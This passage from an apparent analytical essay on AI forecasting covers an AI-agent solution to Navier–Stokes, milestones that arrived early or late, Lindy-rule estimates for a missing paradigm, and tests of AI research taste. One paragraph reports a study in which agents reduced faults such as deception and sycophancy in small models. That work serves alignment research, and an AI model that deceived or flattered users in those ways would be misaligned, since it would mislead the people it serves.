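- ν is the viscosity, or internal friction, which smooths out differences in speed.
- f is any outside force, such as a propeller.

Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The official problem can be solved either by proving that flows without an outside force always stay smooth, or by giving an example of a flow that breaks down, which may include an outside force if that force is smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes an example of the second kind. A fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force creates a vortex that spirals inward and stretches. The fluid's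 speed grows without limit, but its total energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks.

The difficulty was keeping the force smooth, since an infinite force could trivially produce an infinite speed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already produced breakdowns by combining an infinite series of flows, but the combined force was too rough to qualify. OpenAI's agents produced a breakdown with a smooth force. About 100 of them first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI then gave that solution to about 10,000 agents working on Navier–Stokes. They had a proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model took 17 hours to translate it into Lean. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars.

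Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had worked on related problems with Levent Alpöge, suggested that OpenAI may have benefited from work the two did using its models. OpenAI denies seeing that work but cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use improved its models.

The result does not contradict a forecast of 60 percent, which means that the event is more likely than not. What is surprising is that it came within a year. The panel's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains. To count by 2040, a solution therefore has to appear within about 13 years of the survey. If the chance q of that is spread evenly over T years, the chance in any one year is

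1 − (1 − q)^(1/T)

With q = 0.6 and T = 13, this is about 7 percent. The panel's forecast of about 20 percent by 2030 covers three years, so it also gives about 7 percent a year. The median expert's figures therefore implied that a solution in the first year was possible but unlikely. Events that good forecasters give a 7 percent chance happen about once in 14 times, so one such surprise would be only weak evidence of poor forecasting.

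The early solution does count in favour of people who thought one was more likely. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps to run the panel, gave 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040, which implies 12 to 16 percent a year. The early solution was about twice as likely on his figures as on the median expert's, so it should double the odds that his view was the better one. Mayland relied heavily on a remark by Demis Hassabis in early 2025 that DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Hassabis was nearly right about the date, but another company solved one first.

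The panel's forecasts for programming and FrontierMath were also too low, which strengthens the case against it. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, followed in November. As in the persuasion tournament, however, these surprises are not independent.

Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is stricter in one way, since it requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Before OpenAI's announcement, the median forecast was December 2035. Forecasters there still gave a 26.5 percent chance of success before 2030, more than the panel did, perhaps because Metaculus does not require the Clay Institute's two-year wait. Only 17 people had answered, so the difference may mean little.

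OpenAI's result may not meet the independence condition, because its staff chose the problems, moved agents between them and passed useful ideas from one group to another. For the same reason, it may not meet the milestone in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which researchers expected a system to solve a problem of this kind without further human input in about 27 years. Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis comes closer to meeting that milestone.

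### Milestones that came late

Driverless cars are the best-known AI milestone to fall behind forecasts. In 2016 John Zimmer, then president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In the last quarter of 2024, driverless cars provided about 0.27 percent of American ride-hailing trips.

Current forecasts disagree about how fast that share will grow. Mayland assumes that it doubles every year, which gives 2.2 percent in 2027 and 17.3 percent in 2030. The median expert on the panel expects 7.3 percent in 2027, which would require it to triple every year, but only 20 percent in 2030. Mayland thinks the experts give too little weight to factories, regulators and the need to expand city by city. He expects AI's abilities to grow faster than their use in the world. A serious accident could also stop growth for a year,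 which would halve the later figures in a forecast of annual doubling.

Household robots are also behind forecast. In 2016 AI researchers expected a machine to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee by about 2021. By 2022 they had moved the date to 2027. Robots have since folded clothes in company demonstrations, and robots running the π0.5 model have tidied unfamiliar homes, but neither shows that a robot can do a family's chores every day without help. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected a machine to be able to do the electrical wiring of a new house in about 17 years.

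Predictions about jobs have also failed. In *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), the anonymous site AI Forecast Ledger marks four of its five settled predictions as missed, including one that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The site picks the loudest claims, so this is not a fair sample of forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone except AI company leaders had been too pessimistic, superforecasters most of all.

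### Whether checkable digital tasks come first

Broadly, AI has reached checkable digital milestones earlier than forecast, and physical or open-ended ones later. In 2023, AI researchers expected that a machine would wire a house ten years before one solved a problem like Navier–Stokes.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra made ten predictions about AI, covering an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), scored them in August. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of schedule. Several AI systems had perfect scores at that year's Olympiad, and AI had settled more than a dozen open questions. Progress in making videos was roughly on schedule. AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, which involves vendors, budgets and a seating plan, and it was unclear whether an AI agent could yet organise a child's birthday party.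 Neither task requires a robot, and Cotra thinks the wedding would go wrong because of poor reliability and judgement.

Older results fit the summary less well. Many of the milestones that ChatGPT met early, such as writing history essays and answering questions with no definite answer, had no automatic check but did have an enormous supply of written examples. This suggests that either a good check or plenty of data can make a milestone arrive sooner. Folding laundry has neither a good check nor a comparable supply of data.

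The late milestones on Alexander's list included two video games, Angry Birds and StarCraft II, as well as physical tasks. AlphaStar beat professional StarCraft II players in 2019, but it read much of the game's state directly from the software, while the milestone allowed only a video of the screen. Very few companies had a reason to build a system that met such conditions. The survey asked what would be feasible if a leading laboratory tried, so these two milestones may not have been late.

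Adoption does not always lag behind expectations either, as the revenue forecasts for 2025 show. People needed only a web browser to start paying for a chatbot, whereas each new driverless taxi service needs cars, permits and local testing. The persuasion tournament's forecasters made a similar mistake about hydrogen and carbon capture, so the delays in driverless cars may be due as much to the difficulty of building and deploying physical things as to any weakness in AI.

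Cotra adds that the ten tasks were partly chosen for being easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Most forecasting questions have the same bias, because someone has to be able to grade the answers. The record may therefore exaggerate how fast AI is improving at work that is hard to turn into a forecasting question.

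## How long a missing idea would delay general AI

None of these track records covers the discovery of a new paradigm, because nobody can write a checkable question about an idea that nobody has had. People still argue that AGI must be far off because LLMs cannot become AGI and a new paradigm is needed. Most of the dispute is about whether LLMs are enough, but even if they are not, the conclusion depends on how long new paradigms take to arrive.

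### Alexander's estimate

Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm and asks how new it would have to be. He arranges AI systems on something like an evolutionary tree, where today's chatbots share a recent common ancestor and branched off from other neural networks long ago. These are his landmarks:

| Date | Landmark |
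|---|---|
| 1950s | Neural networks |
| 1967 | Networks with several layers |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning |
| 2017 | The transformer and LLMs |
| 2022 | Training on human feedback, and chatbots |
| 2024 | Step-by-step reasoning, with more computing time per question |

Alexander expects AGI to use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. LeCun accepts deep learning but rejects LLMs, so in his view AGI needs an advance about as large as the transformer. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which might take an advance as large as deep learning itself.

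To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If *a* years have passed since the last comparable advance, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years is

a / (a + t)

This follows if today is equally likely to fall anywhere between the last such advance and the next. For example, today has an even chance of falling in the first half of that gap, which would make the remaining wait longer than *a*.

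| Size of the missing advance | Years since the last one | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the transformer | 9 | 2029 (3 years) | 2035 (9 years) | 2053 (27 years) |
| Like deep learning | 16 | 2031 (about 5 years) | 2042 (16 years) | 2074 (48 years) |

Alexander stresses that even someone who is certain that AGI needs another transformer-sized idea should see a 25 percent chance of getting it within three years, about when many people who trust LLMs expect AGI. That is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the chance of AGI in the next decade because they think it needs a new paradigm.

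The same formula gives a 25 percent chance of waiting past 2053 for an advance comparable to the transformer, and a 10 percent chance of waiting more than 81 years. The average wait is infinite because the probability of a longer wait falls so slowly. The median wait also grows for as long as no such advance comes. If none has come by 2035, *a* will be 18 and the median wait will be another 18 years.

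### How far to trust the rule

The rule uses only the time since the last advance and leaves out earlier gaps. On Alexander's own list, those gaps range from two to 43 years. The longest, from 1967 to 2010, included periods when most researchers had given up on neural networks and computers were too slow to train large ones. Neither is true now, but the gap shows that a promising approach can go decades without a major advance.

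The choice of landmark matters even more. If the missing idea is about as big as the reasoning models of 2024, *a* is 2 and the median wait is two years. If it is as big as the neural network, *a* is about 70 and the median date is near the end of the century. Nobody can measure the size of an idea that does not exist yet, so a forecaster can get almost any date by choosing a different landmark.

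The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project considered a related formula for AGI as a whole. It sets the chance of success in a given year at 1/(Y + m), where Y is the number of years people have already tried and m is based on the record of other ambitious projects. One example used nuclear energy, a cure for cancer and the internet, which together had two successes in 88 years of effort, or one every 44 years. With m at 44 and AGI research starting in 1956, the formula gives a 0.9 percent chance for 2022. Alexander's rule gives a 10 percent chance of another idea as big as the transformer in the next year. The two figures concern different events, but much of the difference comes from counting from 1956 instead of 2017.

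Alexander expects the next paradigm sooner than the rule predicts, because AI has added researchers at an unprecedented rate since 2017. New paradigms may get harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones, but he argues that growing fields add enough researchers to keep the time between advances roughly constant in practice. His prediction is plausible, though most of the new researchers work on improving LLMs, and many may never look for a replacement.

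AGI might also need more than one idea. Suppose it needs two transformer-sized ideas and researchers look for both at once, with independent chances of success. The chance of having both within *t* years is then

(t / (9 + t))²

and the median wait rises from 9 years to about 22. If researchers can start looking for one idea only after they have found the other, and the clock starts again at nine years, the median is about 28 years.

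Finally, turning an idea into a working system takes time. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer. Alexander attributes most of that delay to scaling up and points out that companies now have the computers, so a laboratory that believed in a new paradigm could quickly train a very large model. This is a strong point about computing power, but the data may not exist. For example, a model that learns from physical action could use the same chips as an LLM but not the trillions of words of text that LLMs are trained on. The laboratory would also have to recognise the right idea, as few people did with the transformer in 2017.

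Alexander adds that the need for a new paradigm may cause no visible delay. In the past, new paradigms let scaling continue when more computing power stopped improving results under the old ones. If LLMs stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the proposals they already have, before progress resumes where it stopped. The best forecast would then be to extend the present trend, whether or not LLMs are enough for general AI.

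This assumes that a good proposal already exists and that companies will notice when they need it. They might not notice, since test scores can keep rising while a model still lacks an ability that no test requires. Without a stall in progress to prompt a search, the missing idea might get little funding for years because LLMs were doing so well at everything else.

### Even odds of a missing idea

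Demis Hassabis said in a January 2026 interview with Big Technology that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs." He suggested continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of long inputs, and better long-term reasoning and planning. Later that year he put the odds of needing such breakthroughs at about 50 percent, Transformer reported.

To illustrate, we can combine his odds with the Lindy rule in a rough calculation. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that no idea is missing, a 25 percent chance that one transformer-sized idea is missing, and a 25 percent chance that two are. Suppose also that the rest of the work takes three years, that researchers look for both ideas at once, and that companies can use a new idea immediately.

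| Years from now | Chance of AGI if nothing is missing | If one idea is missing | If two are missing | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 25% | 6% | 58% |
| 10 | 100% | 53% | 28% | 70% |
| 20 | 100% | 69% | 48% | 79% |
| 30 | 100% | 77% | 59% | 84% |

In the combined forecast, AGI is more likely than not within three years, but there is about a one in six chance that it takes more than 30. A 50 percent chance that an idea is missing therefore hardly changes the most likely date, but it adds a long tail of later dates. Someone who was 90 percent sure that an idea was missing, but accepted the other estimates, would give AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within about 12 years. For someone who was certain, it would be about 15 years.

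These figures rest on the optimistic assumption that extending current models succeeds on schedule whenever no idea is missing. They may also overestimate the size of the missing ideas. Genewein and colleagues treat continual learning and longer working memory as developments of the present paradigm, so what Hassabis calls a big idea may be closer in size to the reasoning models of 2024 than to the transformer. If *a* is 2, the chance of finding one such idea within three years rises from 25 to 60 percent.

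### Several routes at once

A missing idea on one route delays AGI only until another route succeeds. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project built this into its model. Each route needs enough hardware and the right software, so it succeeds at the later of the two dates, and AGI arrives when the earliest route succeeds:

AGI date = earliest over all routes of (later of hardware date and software date)

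The project estimates the hardware date by dividing a likely budget by the price of computing power and comparing the result with estimates of how much computing the route requires. One such estimate is based on the computing that a human brain does between birth and adulthood. The software date depends on the route. A brain emulation needs a scanner and the neuroscience to interpret the scan, and the project adds time to overcome legal and social barriers.

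The dates in this example are invented:

| Route | Hardware ready | Software ready | Route succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended LLMs | 2029 | 2032 | 2032 |
| World models | 2031 | 2036 | 2036 |
| Learning from experience | 2038 | 2034 | 2038 |
| Brain emulation | 2035 | 2060 | 2060 |

AGI arrives in 2032 through extended LLMs. If LLMs lack an idea that takes until 2050 to find, AGI arrives in 2036 through world models instead, so an idea that is 18 years late delays AGI by four years. A better scanner would not change the date unless it saved at least 25 years.

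To account for methods that nobody has proposed yet, the project used its count of six methods in the 65 years since AI research began, which suggests about a 9 percent chance each year that somebody proposes a new one. Alexander's rule gives a similar figure of 10 percent for the coming year, but the project's figure doesn't account for whether the new method works. The project also considered adding about 20 years for a new method to scale up, which is much longer than Alexander expects.

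Taking the earliest of several uncertain forecasts produces two opposite errors. One is that the earliest forecast tends to be too early. Suppose three routes would each succeed in 2040, but each forecast, independently of the others, is equally likely to be five years too early or five years too late. The earliest forecast is then 2035 seven times out of eight, and about 2036 on average.

Within a route, the error goes the other way and makes the forecast too late. If hardware and software will both be ready in 2040, and the forecasts have the same errors as before, the later of the two forecasts is 2045 three times out of four, and its average is 2042.5. With three routes and two requirements for each, the two errors nearly cancel, and the average forecast is about 2039. With six routes it is about 2037, because at least one route is more likely to have a forecast that is too early. The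 project did not correct for either error because it was unclear which was larger.

The routes to general AI are not independent, which lowers the chance that at least one succeeds. If three routes each had an independent 30 percent chance of success by 2035, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 66 percent. But if all three needed the same breakthrough in continual learning, the chance could be much lower. If that breakthrough had a 50 percent chance of arriving in time, and each route then had an independent 60 percent chance of success, each would still succeed 30 percent of the time overall, but the chance that at least one succeeded would fall to 47 percent.

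In practice, routes to general AI share many requirements. Most use the same chips, so a long interruption in chip production would delay them together. LLMs, robots with world models and Sutton's agents may all need a way to keep learning without forgetting. Evolving intelligence in a simulation and training a neural network may both depend on finding the right data or environment. The project calls the worry that such environments are rare the "hard paths hypothesis". Having several routes protects well against delay when only one of them lacks an idea, but much less when they all need the same missing idea.

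### Whether current models could find the idea

The missing idea might also come from AI. If models can do the research, even someone who believes LLMs will never be AGI should expect a shorter wait.

The best measurement so far is *TasteVal*, in which Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) test what they call experimental research taste, meaning how well a researcher designs experiments and learns from the results. The test has eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data to pretrain a language model. The model being tested describes each experiment in words. A separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so a model cannot score well just by programming well. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours on one H100 chip.

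Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, to work under the same conditions and with the same coding agent as the models. They compared each model with the best human attempt. If that attempt needs 40 hours of computing time to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, including computing, while the human attempts cost $9,123.

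The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of the final result, regardless of how long it took, has doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Models have mostly become faster at reaching good solutions. The slower trend is probably more relevant to finding an idea that no one has had yet.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model check 540 of the submissions against the published literature and sort them into four classes: tuning a known recipe, combining known parts, modifying the structure of a known part, and inventing a new part. None of the 540 submissions, and none of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, counted as an invention. Better runs tended to contain more combinations and modifications, and modifications were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol.

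This is weak evidence that current models cannot invent, because the human experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20 percent were tuned versions of known methods, 72 percent were combinations and 8 percent were modifications. A fixed problem with a 40-hour limit rewards good use of known methods, and few people would attempt a new paradigm under those conditions. The result shows what models do on ordinary research problems, but it hardly tests whether they could have an unusual idea.

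TasteVal also makes research easier than usual, because the problem is already chosen and a reliable score follows soon after each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and validation data on four problems, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. The older Opus 4.5 lost a similar share, so there is no sign here that models are improving more slowly when the goal is vague. Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

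In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop whole training methods. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour, looked at the score and tried again. For every fault, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

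Twenty-eight safety researchers each spent up to eight hours on an idea for one of seven faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting from a human idea did not help the agents, though all of them had read papers by human researchers.

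The agents' scores rose while the variety of methods they tried stayed about the same or fell slightly, so they did not need a wider range of ideas to make progress. They searched hard among related methods, which works when a benchmark measures the fault. But when an idea is missing, perhaps nobody knows which family of methods to search or what score to maximise.

AI has also helped improve the technology it runs on. Genewein and colleagues mention systems that have found faster methods of matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks, and improved the circuits of chips in production. Such gains increase effective compute and could shorten the search for a new paradigm by making experiments cheaper, but they extend existing technology.

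The strongest sceptical view that Sarma and colleagues describe is that current models cannot invent their successors, because a breakthrough needs conceptual leaps that these systems cannot reliably make. If this is right, AI can speed up experiments without bringing the breakthrough any closer.

In 2026, models found mathematical arguments that no person had found, which counts against the broadest form of this view. But a paradigm is harder to recognise than a proof, because researchers can test an architecture properly only by training a large model. Models also remain weak at choosing what to work on, as Anthropic's TASTE test of research proposals suggested.

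The sceptical view may also overstate how original the idea has to be. Translation systems had used attention for several years before 2017, alongside a recurrent network. The transformer removed the recurrent network and combined attention with other techniques, most of which already existed. By TasteVal's standards, this might count as a modification rather than an invention. If the next paradigm is another unusually good modification, current models already do the right kind of work, and the difficulty is choosing which of many modifications is worth a large training run.

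A version of Hassabis's Einstein Test would give better evidence than any of these studies. Developers could train a model only on text from before 2017 and see whether it designed something like the transformer, and whether it picked that design out from its other proposals. A success would seriously weaken the sceptics' case, but a failure would be hard to interpret because the model would have less text to learn from than today's models.

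How much AI shortens the wait depends on which part of research is slow. If AI made all research twice as fast, the nine-year median for a transformer-sized idea would fall to four and a half years. If half of the time went on experiments, which AI made 2.3 times as efficient, and half on human thought that AI could not speed up, the median would fall only to about six and a half. If the idea depended entirely on an insight that only people could have, the median would stay at nine. These are illustrations, but they show why the dispute over invention matters more than the exact size of TasteVal's multiplier.

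### Current forecasts

Some forecasters build their models around this kind of acceleration. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project. With his assumptions, last updated in August 2026, the project's model gives a median date of mid-2030 for superintelligence, which is AI far beyond human ability. When Jaffe and Sherburn replaced his estimate of how fast research taste improves with their own, the median moved to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the ability to choose problems, which they did not measure, improves as fast as what they did measure.

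The table compares his forecast with those of people who have different views of the missing idea. Amodei's and LeCun's forecasts come from Sarma and colleagues, and Hassabis's comes from Kanchwala. Legg's earlier estimates come from The Decoder, and Digg reported his newer one in November 2026 in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What it assumes about new ideas |
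|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, January 2026 | Models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years | None needed, because models that are good at coding and research help build the next ones |
| Shane Legg, updated November 2026 | Minimal AGI before 2028: 65% (provisional). Earlier estimate: 50% by 2028, with full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI | Evolutions of the present methods, to judge by the DeepMind report he co-wrote |
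| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI in two to three years | About even odds that one or two big ideas are missing |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Superintelligence, median mid-2030 | AI takes over research, including the choice of experiments |
| Yann LeCun, October 2024 | Human-level AI in "several years if not a decade", possibly much longer | A new architecture with a world model |

The forecasts are for different kinds of AGI. Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, which is much closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, Legg's earlier estimate would put full AGI between 2031 and 2034, while Hassabis expects AGI as he defines it by late 2029.

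Hassabis has also shortened his forecast quickly. The Chinese news site The Paper (2026), in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”*, traces his statements over the year. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years and named computing power as the biggest bottleneck. In June he said three to five years, give or take one, and by October he said two to three. One reason The Paper gives for the latest change is progress at Isomorphic Labs, his drug discovery company. That progress shows that AI is useful in science, but it doesn't show that anyone has solved continual learning or found the other ideas he thought might be missing.

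Company leaders have a fairly good recent record of forecasting AI progress. Over the 18 months that Todd scored, what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. If the same ratio held for Hassabis's forecast, AGI would take two to nine years. But known methods kept working throughout that period, so the record is weak evidence of how well company leaders can predict a discovery.

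LeCun made his forecast two years ago, before much of the recent progress, yet its central range ends around 2034. That is about when Alexander's rule gives even odds of another transformer-sized idea. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a much later date, 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. So LeCun, the best-known advocate of a new paradigm, expects AGI sooner than many experts expect it by any route, even though he thinks the industry is pursuing the wrong approach.
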